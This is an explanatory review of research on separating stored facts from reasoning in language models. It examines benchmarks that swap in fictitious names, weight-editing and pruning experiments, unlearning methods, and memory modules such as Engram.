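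A method of proof, such as proof by contradiction, is closest to a pure skill. A textbook can describe it in one sentence: assume the opposite of what you want to prove, and derive something impossible. A model could recite that sentence and still be unable to find the contradiction in a new problem. It probably needs many worked examples, each full of particular facts, to learn how to find one.

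There is some evidence that models learn methods from examples. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which pretraining documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each factual answer depended on a mostly different set of documents, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems of the same type, a document tended to have a similar influence on every answer, and the influential documents often demonstrated the procedure in formulas or code. So a model can learn a method for many problems from one document, but it can learn a person's birthday only from a document that mentions it. The study searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the pretraining text, and it did not test whether the network stores facts and methods separately.

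The five cases differ in how much else depends on them and how easily a line in the prompt could replace them. Both are matters of degree, so any boundary is partly a choice. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) draws it at named entities, so the dates of Barack Obama's presidency count as factual knowledge, while arithmetic, physical laws and the concept of a university count as general. This rule is practical for building tests, but a core that lost only facts about named entities would still store a great deal of knowledge, including every word, table and theorem in the list.

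### Four claims about separation

People who call knowledge and reasoning separable may be making any of four claims:

- Tests can measure them separately, with one score that depends only on stored facts and another that depends only on reasoning.
- Someone could delete facts from the weights of a trained model without harming its reasoning.
- Developers could design a network that keeps its facts in one part and reasons with another.
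- A model could learn to reason from training text that teaches it few facts.

These claims can be true or false independently. A test could separate two abilities that share all their weights, just as a stopwatch and a barbell measure a runner's speed and strength separately, although both depend on the same legs. Attaching a document store gives a model another place for facts but doesn't remove the facts already in the network, as the OCC-RAG models show.

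The distinction also helps reconcile two of Karpathy's remarks that appear to conflict. In July 2024, in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's blog (2024), Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A year later, Karpathy called the two "unrelated". Both remarks can be right, because a model can learn two different abilities from the same sentences. Karpathy's solution was to have large models rewrite the training text into a better form, which is why models would have to get larger before they could get smaller. This relies on the fourth claim being true, but it does not require anyone to find the facts in a finished network.

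Evidence for any of the last three claims has to come from tests, because a researcher who removes facts from a model must then measure what remains. If the tests don't separate factual knowledge from reasoning, the results can't show which of the two the removal affected.

### Replacing the familiar names

One way to separate factual knowledge from reasoning is to keep a reasoning problem the same but remove the familiar facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) prepared 12 questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. They made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its names, dates and numbers, which gave 12,000 fictitious counterparts to the 1,200 real questions. Rules kept each version consistent. For example, if an article reported nine injured and five dead among fourteen casualties, the new numbers also had to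 add up. The model always had the article in its prompt, so it needed no stored facts about the subject.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent, which means it made 78 percent more errors. The size of the change depended on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Change on fictitious articles | Models with a statistically significant fall |
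| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning, where the replacements change the answer | −6.5 to −8.1 points | 9 of 9 |
| Finding a stated answer, where the replacements change it | −1.9 to −9.3 points | 6 of 9 |
| Reasoning, where the answer stays the same | +1.5 to −6.0 points | 3 of 9 |

The reasoning questions cover arithmetic, dates and other inferences. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct in the last of these categories.

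Models do not seem to get most of these reasoning questions wrong by skipping the reasoning and answering from memory. If they did, their wrong answers about a fictitious article would often be the right answers about the real one. Tighidet and colleagues found that this was true of only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of the wrong answers to reasoning questions. The invented names might have given the models nothing to recall, so the researchers also tested four models on articles that kept the real names and changed only the dates and numbers. The rate was still 2 to 3 percent.

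Direct recall therefore explains few of the errors on fictitious articles, but memory could still help with the real articles. If a model misreads a date in an article about the Apollo programme, it may correct the mistake from memory. The model would lose this help in the fictitious version, but its wrong answer need not be the real date.

The drop on questions that only require finding a stated answer makes the results harder to interpret. Those questions involve little reasoning, so part of the problem may be that unfamiliar text is harder to read or copy. Some of the text is also odd, such as a passage apparently adapted from the article on France that describes a "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" as a semi-presidential system, where the original presumably had the Fifth Republic. A model that answers the question about this passage incorrectly may have failed because of the odd description,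 not the subtraction required.

More reasoning didn't remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort. In the one model for which the researchers could count names in the training data, the gap wasn't clearly larger for articles with more common names. Familiarity evidently matters, but nobody has yet established why.

On MemoReason, trouble with strange names can therefore look like weak reasoning. Stored facts can also look like reasoning, because a memorised times table or the number of days in March is as useful in a fictitious article as in a real one.

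Gu and colleagues used the same idea on a larger scale. They built two collections of more than 6,000 linked documents with the same structure. In one, Geoffrey Hinton and Toronto keep their names, and in the other they become Caleb Ardent and Metrovale. The "knowledge advantage gap" is

KA = P_real − P_invented

where each P is a model's score on matching tasks, such as questions that combine facts from several documents. Without documents, a model should score close to zero on questions about the invented world, so the gap measures the benefit of stored facts. When models could search the documents, the gap narrowed but did not close. This agrees with MemoReason: even when the necessary facts are available, models do better with names they know.

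### Fast answers and slow ones

Another approach compares two ways of answering the same question. Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions first immediately and then after writing out their reasoning. They count the accuracy of the fast answers as knowledge and the improvement from slow answers as reasoning:

reasoning = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

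Writing out reasoning corrects some of a model's wrong answers but also makes some of its right answers wrong. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it corrected the answers to 13.8 percent of the questions and made 17.7 percent wrong that had been right, a net loss of 3.9 percentage points.

The measure gives plausible results across subjects. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, written reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but reduced it by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. Writing out the steps helps with multi-step calculations, while a question about a treaty often depends on whether the model remembers the treaty.

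Across model sizes, however, the results are hard to believe as measures of reasoning:

| Llama model | Fast accuracy ("knowledge") | Slow accuracy | Difference ("reasoning") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion weights | 52.4% | 55.9% | 3.5 points |
| 8 billion weights | 60.3% | 65.7% | 5.4 points |
| 70 billion weights | 81.1% | 82.4% | 1.3 points |

By this measure, the 8-billion-weight model has four times as much reasoning ability as the 70-billion-weight one. A more likely explanation is that the larger model solves more problems without writing anything down, and the measure counts those solutions as knowledge. The larger model also has fewer wrong answers left to correct. This weakens the conclusion of Yang and colleagues that larger models gain more in knowledge than in reasoning. (Their closing section reports the opposite, but their figures support the version in the abstract.)

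Fast accuracy also includes lucky guesses, since random guessing is right a quarter of the time when there are four options. The measure can also count recall as reasoning, because writing intermediate text helps models retrieve facts, as with the tenth king of Nepal.

Yang and colleagues also compared each layer's output under the two prompts, one of which calls for an answer as the next word and the other for an explanation. The lower layers behaved similarly while the higher ones diverged. The researchers conclude that models retrieve knowledge mainly in the lower layers and reason mainly in the higher ones. But the higher layers are closer to the output, which differs between the prompts, so these layers would have to diverge even if knowledge and reasoning were mixed throughout the network.

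### Labelling each step

A third method examines what a model writes before its answer. In *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models* (2024), Jin, Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce worked solutions in which every step began with a marker for either memory or reasoning. They then fine-tuned smaller models to write solutions in this format.

The labels had some effect. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 82.3 percent on three sets of questions with them, and 79.8 percent when the researchers shuffled them during training. Memory steps were easier to identify than reasoning steps. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, classified 89 to 94 percent of the memory steps as containing factual knowledge, but only 71 to 78 percent of the reasoning steps as containing reasoning.

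GPT-4o also classified the fine-tuned Llama model's errors, and attributed 78 to 98 percent of them to reasoning, depending on the set of questions. An example from Jin and colleagues shows how much that share depends on how errors are classified. The model was asked where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, with a bank, a library, a department store and a mall as the options. It recalled that revolving doors are common in department stores and malls, and chose the department store instead of the correct answer, the bank. Jin and colleagues call this a reasoning error because everything the model recalled was true. But the model never recalled that banks use revolving doors for security, and with that fact it would hardly have needed to reason.

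When a model fails to recall a fact, that fact is missing from its written steps, so this method tends to count the error as a failure of reasoning. The method can also mistake reasoning for recall. If a model writes "Ilse Marran was born by the sea" in a memory step, it may have stored that sentence or inferred it from her birthplace. The written steps also may not match the computation that produced the answer. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that problems with several linked steps may not divide neatly into recall and reasoning.

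### What a mixed score can hide

Most benchmarks require both facts and reasoning, so a single score can't show which of the two has changed. Suppose each question requires two stored facts and one inference. A model recalls each fact with a probability of 90 percent and makes the inference correctly 80 percent of the time. If these are independent, it gets 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 65 percent, of the questions right. A researcher then edits the weights to remove facts, and the score falls to 20 percent. There are at least two possible explanations:

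| What the edit changed | Recall of each fact | Correct inferences | Score without the facts in the prompt | Score with the facts in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 90% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Facts only | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Reasoning only | 90% | 25% | 20% | 25% |

The models in the last two rows have the same ordinary score, but only the first still reasons as well as before.

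A total score can also stay nearly the same when reasoning gets much worse. If only 100 of 1,000 questions require reasoning, and accuracy on those falls from 80 to 40 percent, the total drops by only 4 points. Comparisons between models have the same problem. Goedecke illustrates the progress of small models with a Gemma model that scores about 65 percent on MMLU, compared with about 44 percent for GPT-3, which is 58 times its size. The Gemma model may score higher because it reasons better, because it has stored more of the facts that MMLU tests, or both.

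Even a test designed to require reading can become partly a test of memory. MuSiQue, a set of questions released in 2021, was designed to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. Gu and colleagues note that Llama 3.3 70B scores over 26 percent without the text, on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Savkin and colleagues report gains on MuSiQue and other benchmarks for their small models, but they built part of their training data from MuSiQue's training passages. Their results on following the supplied text are therefore better evidence than the MuSiQue gains that the models rely less on stored facts.

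Supplying the facts in the prompt, as in the last column of the table, is a fairer way to test reasoning after a model has lost facts. But MemoReason suggests that a model that had lost its facts about real people and places might read their names as if they were invented, and score several points lower even if it could reason as well as before. Researchers can check for this by including questions that only require finding an answer stated in the prompt. If accuracy on those questions falls as far as accuracy on the reasoning questions, the lower reasoning score is weak evidence that the model has become worse at reasoning.

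## What does a trained model lose when its stored facts are cut out?

One way to find out whether reasoning depends on stored facts is to remove parts of a trained model's weights, then test it with and without the facts in the prompt. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this with the language model OLMo 2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They removed the parts of the weights that matter to few texts, rather than targeting particular facts. The model then recited almost none of the passages it had memorised. It also recalled fewer facts, and its mathematics scores fell by between a quarter and a third, but it did about as well as before on logic problems.

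### Why rarely used directions look flat

A direction, here, is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. Curvature measures how sharply the loss climbs as the weights move that way. Near a low point of the loss, moving a distance a along a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about

½ λ a²

Earlier studies found high curvature around memorised texts, because a small change in the weights can break an exact sequence. Those studies looked at one text at a time. Merullo and colleagues average over many texts, which reverses the pattern. Suppose 1,000 texts all depend on one direction, which helps the model match pronouns to names, while only Ilse Marran's biography depends on another:

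| | Pronoun direction | Marran direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texts that depend on it | 1,000 | 1 |
| Curvature for each of those texts | 2 | 100 |
| Curvature averaged over all texts | 2 | 0.1 |
| Rise in average loss after a step of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Rise in loss on Marran's biography | 0.25 | 12.5 |

A step along the second direction ruins the model's recall of the biography but barely changes the average loss. Each memorised text depends on its own directions, so the average loss is nearly flat along all of them, while it curves along directions that many texts share. But a flat direction doesn't necessarily store a fact, because a skill that few texts require would look just as flat.

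### The edit, step by step

1. **Collect.** The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix W in the feed-forward layers, they recorded the vectors going in (the activations) and the gradients of the loss on the output side.
2. **Find the directions.** From these records they computed two matrices, one for the activations and one for the gradients, and split each into its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the average squared size of the recorded vectors along it. Pairing a gradient eigenvector uᵢ with an activation eigenvector vⱼ gives one component of W. Its curvature is roughly λᵢμⱼ, the product of the two eigenvalues.
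3. **Keep the most curved.** They ranked the components by curvature and kept them from the top down until they had 60 percent of the total.
4. **Drop the rest.** They set the other components to zero and rebuilt the matrix:

W′ = Σ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢvⱼᵀ, summed over the pairs they kept

The second step uses an approximation called K-FAC, which avoids computing a table with a row and a column for every weight. An edit that keeps 60 percent of the curvature can still drop most of the components. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 for the gradients and 3 and 1 for the activations, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first has 60 percent of the total, so the edit drops the other three.

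Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three matrices in each of feed-forward layers 23, 24 and 25. The edit needs no list of texts to forget, but they used known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

### What the edited model could still do

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% → 81.2% |
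| Open-book questions | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% → 72.0% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% | TriviaQA alone: 78.0% → 64.8% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K, school word problems: 67.5% → 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Passages from the training data: 99.9% → 3.4% |

The two TriviaQA results are the most useful comparison for separating facts from general capability. The model lost 13 points when it had to recall the answer and 4 when it could read the answer, so most of the damage was to recall.

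The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the top row suggests. The 106 percent comes from the true-or-false expressions, where the edited model got 12 more of the 250 questions right, which could be chance. Across all 27 tasks in the same collection, BIG-Bench Hard, the average fell from 49.9 to 47.5 percent. On some of them the unedited model was already close to guessing. For example, it scored 20.4 percent at tracking five shuffled objects, where guessing among five answers would score 20. Tasks the model couldn't do before the edit can't show whether the edit damaged its reasoning, so a stronger model would be a better test.

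The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would make it equally uncertain, rose from 19.04 to 22.84. The unedited OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights has a perplexity of 23.19 on the same text, so by this measure the edit did nearly as much harm as replacing the model with one a seventh of its size.

But general damage doesn't explain the pattern of losses. Merullo and colleagues also tried BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which weights to switch off from a list of memorised passages. It raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, to 23.59, yet the model kept 90 percent of its GSM8K score and nearly all of its closed-book TriviaQA score. But the model still recited 60 percent of a set of famous quotations that were not on the list, compared with 16 percent after the curvature edit.

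### The sheep problem

In one GSM8K question, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly worked out 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Other results also suggest that calculation is especially affected. On a test of university-level subjects, the model's score in mathematics fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its score in computer science stayed at about 26 percent. Its score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent, and its score on counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 percent.

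The model may have memorised its sums. There are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so a large model could store many of the answers, and losing them would be much like losing birthplaces. Or the model may calculate the answers using a precise method that few texts need. The edit would then have removed a real skill along with the facts, because both look flat. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open, and the earlier research they cite supports both possibilities. One study found that models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, and another found that they add numbers using trigonometry.

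Sorting the errors by how common each sum is would help to show whether the model lost stored answers or whether the cut damaged its machinery for calculating. If the model had stored its answers, familiar sums should survive better than unusual ones. If the machinery was damaged, the model would be more likely to make a particular kind of error, such as failing to carry a digit, in both familiar and unusual sums.

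Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* suggests training a few useful abilities back in after the edit. Giving the edited model a calculator would also help with arithmetic, since it still set up the sheep problem correctly. Neither would help with other rare skills that the benchmarks don't test.

### Why most of the facts remain

The edited model kept at least 74 percent of its score on every closed-book test, so the edit fell far short of removing all its stored facts. The model seems to have lost more of the rarer facts. Across 26 kinds of fact, accuracy changed by only a few points for common ones, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78 percent for the chief executives of companies. The frequency ranking is rough because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

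We would expect this from the averaging. If thousands of texts mention that Paris is the capital of France, the directions behind that fact affect the loss on thousands of texts, so we can't use curvature to distinguish them from the directions behind grammar. A stricter threshold would remove more facts, but probably more skills too. Ordinary weights have no boundary between facts and skills, so a developer can't switch off the facts alone, as they could with a purpose-built memory.

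The result is still fairly close to Karpathy's cognitive core, which would keep common knowledge and lose obscure facts. But some of the missing facts may only be hidden, like those that came back when Palit and colleagues undid the common shift. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased anything, and they expect further training could restore memorised text.

The same edit worked better on an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its pictures. The share of wrong labels it reproduced fell from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. A random label doesn't help classify any other picture, so removing it didn't hurt accuracy on the others, but few facts in a language model are so isolated.

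### Later work with the same measure

No independent group appears to have repeated the language-model experiment. Two methods from 2026 use the same approximation for the opposite purpose, to change a model without damaging it. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses it to edit facts. *CurvDelta* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach new skills and to remove chosen knowledge. It estimates curvature from 256 web texts, then confines every change to the flat directions. Xiao, Liang and colleagues report that it balances learning and forgetting better than the methods they compared it with.

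This supports the idea that flat directions matter little for most text. But if Merullo and colleagues are right, those directions also contain rare facts and what the model needs for arithmetic, and a sample of 256 texts would reveal little of this. Xiao and colleagues test closed-book recall on TriviaQA and another question set, which should catch some of the losses, but probably not those of very obscure facts.

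*ReasonAny* (2026) concludes that reasoning is located mainly in weights with low gradients. This seems to contradict the link between reasoning and high curvature, but the gradient for a single weight is not the same as curvature along a direction. The paper took the differences in weights between a reasoning model and a base model and added only some of them to the base model. Adding the differences for the 10 percent of weights with the lowest gradients gave Qwen2.5-7B a GSM8K score of 83 percent, while adding those for the weights with the highest gradients made performance collapse. This result may only show that changing weights to which the model is less sensitive is safer, which is the principle behind CurvDelta.

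### Pruning damages recall first

An older and cruder kind of cut gives similar results. Pruning sets a share of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model cheaper to run. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights and adjusted the remaining weights to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. They then measured how much they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than a twentieth of its original value:

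| Task | Weights they could remove |
| --- | --- |
| Closed-book questions | 30–40% |
| Open-book questions | 50–60% |
| Questions where the passage contradicts the stored fact | 70% |
| Learning a rule from 32 numerical examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The third row is especially informative because a model can't get those answers from memory. The last row covers tasks such as sorting lists of random numbers into two groups, which need almost no knowledge of the world. Jin and colleagues suggest that each independent fact needs additional weights, while one small mechanism for learning from examples can serve many tasks.

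They also pruned the two main kinds of layer separately in one of the models. Removing 60 percent of the feed-forward weights reduced closed-book accuracy by 14 percent more than removing 60 percent of the attention weights. This fits the finding by Kaplan and colleagues that a small model learned almost no new facts when they trained only its attention layers. But the two kinds of layer mattered about equally for learning from examples, so the layers that matter most for facts do other work as well.

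These experiments show that using a text in the prompt is more robust than recalling a fact. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, since finding an answer in a passage or sorting numbers is much easier than working through a long argument. The models are also old, and a recent model trained on far more text may have fewer weights it can lose without harm.

### Directions for reasoning and for memory

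A different approach looks at the vectors inside the network instead of removing weights. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave models from four families questions that mainly require reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5 + 2) * 3?", and questions that mainly require memory, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer they averaged the internal vectors for each group, taken just before the answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

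r = average(reasoning questions) − average(memory questions)

In the middle layers, a question's position along r separated the two groups, in English and Chinese and across subjects from history to physics. The separation was gradual. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in one test required, and the rank correlation between its ratings and position along r was 0.84 in a Llama model and 0.75 in a Mistral model. Programming problems, which require both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the boundary. The direction was present before post-training. Hong and colleagues report that strengthening it while a model answers can improve its reasoning.

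A model could distinguish factual questions from reasoning questions and still use the same weights to answer both, so this doesn't show that facts and reasoning are stored separately. In OLMo 2 7B, GSM8K problems fall on the reasoning side, yet the curvature edit that removed memorised text also cut the model's GSM8K score by a third. Solving these problems depends partly on weights that matter for few other texts.

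*Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a sharper separation for syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the researchers kept only the part of the internal vector along two directions. The model still judged whether syllogisms were valid almost as well as before, but its predictions of ordinary text changed substantially. When they removed only those two directions, its syllogism judgments got worse but its other predictions changed little. In a Gemma 4 model, one direction was enough.

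This separates a logical judgment from general text prediction in both ways, which is stronger evidence than a drop in one score. But the directions lie around the layer where a simple classifier can first detect whether the argument is valid, so they may carry a result from earlier layers without helping to compute it. Those earlier layers could still depend on stored knowledge, including the meanings of words such as "all" and "some".

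### Removing chosen facts

Developers more often want to remove particular material, such as private data or a copyrighted book, than facts in general. Removing particular material is called unlearning, and it tends to damage other knowledge. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, covering ten topics, and had two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, unlearn each set separately. One method, gradient ascent, reverses training, raising the loss on the chosen passages.

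Su and colleagues tested the Llama model with closed-book multiple-choice questions. After unlearning by gradient ascent, its accuracy on the chosen passages fell by 9.3 points, from about 61 percent to 52. Accuracy also fell by 3.6 points on other passages about the same topic and by 2.9 points on unrelated topics, so the model lost knowledge of unrelated subjects well before it had forgotten the chosen passages. Two gentler methods did less harm but also removed less of the chosen knowledge, and with both, the damage was still smaller on less related texts. Before any unlearning, Su and colleagues could predict 70 to 80 percent of the variation in how far gradient ascent's damage would spread in the Llama model, mostly from how similar the chosen passages were to the other texts.

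*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds that the facts a developer wants to keep are damaged most when their internal vectors are close to those of the facts being removed. In *PrivUn* (2026), which studied personal data, forgetting spread to related records through shared representations but did not follow explicit links such as who knows whom. Kaplan and colleagues found similar interference when they taught a model new facts.

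Removal can be much more selective when the facts are arbitrary. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used TOFU, a test in which a model is fine-tuned on details about 200 invented authors. They copied the model and made the copy's attention layers spread their weight more evenly over the prompt, which raised the copy's loss on words that carry facts far more than on words such as "is" and "the". They then trained the original model to imitate the copy, but only on questions about the authors it was supposed to forget.

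When the model had to forget 5 percent of the invented authors, its forgetting score rose from 3 to 78 out of 100, while its usefulness score fell only from 76 to 74. Gradient ascent with the same safeguard for other knowledge reduced the usefulness score to 20. But invented authors are a favourable case, since little else the model knows depends on them. The usefulness score also doesn't measure reasoning, because it is based on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts.

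Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) make the boldest claim for removal in *Digital Metabolism*, arguing that forgetting facts can turn a model into a "pure neural logic core". They trained a model with half a billion weights to forget which countries 15 cities are in, while rewarding it for answering correctly when the prompt contained the country. When the prompt didn't contain the country, the model's recall fell from 100 percent to zero, and a simple classifier could no longer identify the facts from one of its later layers. The model also began dividing its answers to GSM8K math problems into numbered steps, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign of more structured reasoning.

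The only evidence for better reasoning is a set of sample answers without accuracy scores, and the unedited model also wrote out its steps. Removing fifteen facts would also free too little space to notice. One of the study's plots shows the model's internal vectors for cities mixed with those for fruits, so the training may have removed more than the names of the countries.

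## Can facts be kept in a separate part of the network?

Developers can reserve some weights for facts before training starts, instead of removing facts from a finished network. In the designs they have tried, the reserved weights store many rare facts, but the main network still learns much of the common knowledge.

### Looking up short phrases

The largest experiment of this kind is Engram, a memory module from DeepSeek. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that an ordinary transformer wastes several layers working out what familiar names refer to. They cite an example from earlier research in which a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model's vector for "Wales" represents a country in the first three layers, then a royal title, and Diana herself only in the sixth. A table could supply the same information in one step.

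Engram's tables contain trained numbers, not text. At each position, the software takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each phrase into a row number in each of eight tables. The software reads the 16 rows and joins them into one vector.

Hashing is necessary because there are far too many possible phrases to give each its own row. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the tables in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released with Engram built in. The model distinguishes about 99,000 tokens, which can form 9.8 billion pairs, but each table has only 16 million rows. About 600 possible pairs therefore share each row, though most of them never occur in real text. Two phrases that share a row in one table almost always have different rows in the others, so the network can still tell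 them apart.

The retrieved vector depends only on the phrase, so it may be wrong for the context. A gate decides how much of it to use:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here h is the network's current internal vector and k is a vector computed from the retrieved rows, both after RMS normalisation. Each has d entries, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The network multiplies a second vector computed from the rows by α and adds the result to its internal vector. The gate, α, is sensitive to small differences in similarity. With d = 2,560, as in the models that Cheng and colleagues trained, a cosine similarity of 0.05 between h and k gives a gate of 0.93, and −0.05 gives 0.07.

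The gate opens widely at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", but also at the end of "By the way". Engram therefore stores set phrases, only some of which contain facts.

Looking up such short phrases also means that even a fact stored entirely in the tables would need the main network to retrieve it. At the end of "Ilse Marran was born in", the last three tokens are "was born in", which are the same for everybody. The tables can supply information about Marran only at her name, and the main network then has to select her birthplace and carry it to the end of the sentence.

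### Dividing a fixed number of weights

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The unused experts add room for knowledge with little extra computation, as do the unused rows of a table. Cheng and colleagues asked how best to divide these spare weights between experts and table rows. They trained models with different splits at two sizes, 5.7 and 9.9 billion weights, keeping the total number of weights and the computation per token fixed at each size.

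The loss followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest with 20 to 25 percent of the spare weights in the tables. In the larger models, it fell from 1.7248 without tables to 1.7109 near the best setting, less than 1 percent. With about 60 percent in the tables, the models did about as well as with none, and beyond that they did worse. A table returns the same rows for a phrase in any context, so it can't replace the computation that experts do.

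Cheng and colleagues then trained two models with 26.7 billion weights on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, while the other had 55 and kept 5.7 billion of its weights in Engram tables. They also trained a model with 39.5 billion weights, 18.5 billion of them in the tables.

| Test | No Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 26.7 billion | Engram, 39.5 billion |
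| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| TriviaQA (closed-book facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (closed-book facts, many obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

A module intended for facts raised scores by 5 points on BIG-Bench Hard, which tests reasoning, but by only 2 points on TriviaQA and hardly at all on PopQA, which both test factual recall.

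### Why reasoning gained more than recall

The small gain in recall is easier to explain, because both models have the same number of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements suggest that this number largely determines how many facts a network can hold. If so, moving weights from experts to tables creates little extra room. PopQA scores rose by 2 points only when Cheng and colleagues tripled the size of the tables.

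The researchers suggest that Engram improves reasoning by making the network effectively deeper. If the tables identify Diana by the second layer, the layers that would have pieced her name together can do other work. As evidence, they show that the Engram model's early layers come closer to its final prediction than the ordinary model's early layers do to its own. When they compared the two models' internal vectors for names, layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled about layer 12 of the ordinary model.

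They suggest that Engram also frees up the attention layers, which no longer have to join up neighbouring words. On a test that hides several pieces of information in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0 and the ordinary one 84.2. For this comparison they used an earlier copy of the Engram model whose pretraining loss matched the ordinary model's, so the advantage isn't just a result of better text prediction overall. They didn't apply the same control to BIG-Bench Hard.

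The evidence on depth is suggestive, but similar vectors don't show that the saved layers caused the better reasoning. The best position for the tables is also uncertain. In a 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues got the lowest loss from a single module at layer 2, and later positions did worse, as their explanation predicts. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report on a Chinese model family with a similar memory, compared positions from layer 1 to layer 25 and found none consistently best. If relieving the early layers were the main benefit, a module at layer 25 should have been clearly worse.

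A module can also help without storing much. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) adapted Engram to an image-generation model. Most of the module's effect came from the extra pathway through the network, and the learned contents of the table added little. Language has far more fixed phrases than pictures do, so this result may not apply to language models.

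### What happens when the memory is switched off

To find out what the tables contribute, Cheng and colleagues set the tables' output to zero in the finished model with 26.7 billion weights. The model then kept only 29 to 44 percent of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the text is in the prompt. The lowest figure, 29 percent, was on TriviaQA and implies a fall in score from about 51 to 15. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is the model's main store of facts.

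However, this model never ran without its memory during training. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching the memory off therefore makes the results noisy for tasks that combine several abilities, so they concentrated on factual recall and reading. Their test doesn't show whether reasoning would survive without the memory.

The result for facts is ambiguous too. Suppose the tables only identify Ilse Marran, and a later feed-forward layer stores her birthplace. Switching off the tables would still make her birthplace unreachable, even though it is stored in the main network. If Engram does the work of early layers, as proposed, this is quite likely for some facts.

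In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) show how easily a network comes to depend on a part meant to be removable. They reserved some feed-forward neurons for repeated texts, which changed only those neurons, while all other text changed only the rest. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one. Removing the reserved neurons also made it worse at predicting new text, and the damage grew with training, because the other neurons had adjusted to the reserved ones, which were active throughout training.

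Their own design avoids this by using each reserved neuron only occasionally. In their small experiments, 70 percent of the feed-forward neurons were active for every text, and the rest formed a pool of "memorisation sinks". Each text had an identifier that switched on 30 percent of the pool, the same neurons each time the text was repeated. Those neurons are inactive for most other texts, so exact wording can build up in them, whereas other texts keep overwriting it in the shared neurons. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

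Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new texts. The models predicted new text about as well as models trained normally, and at least as well as models that had seen no repeats.

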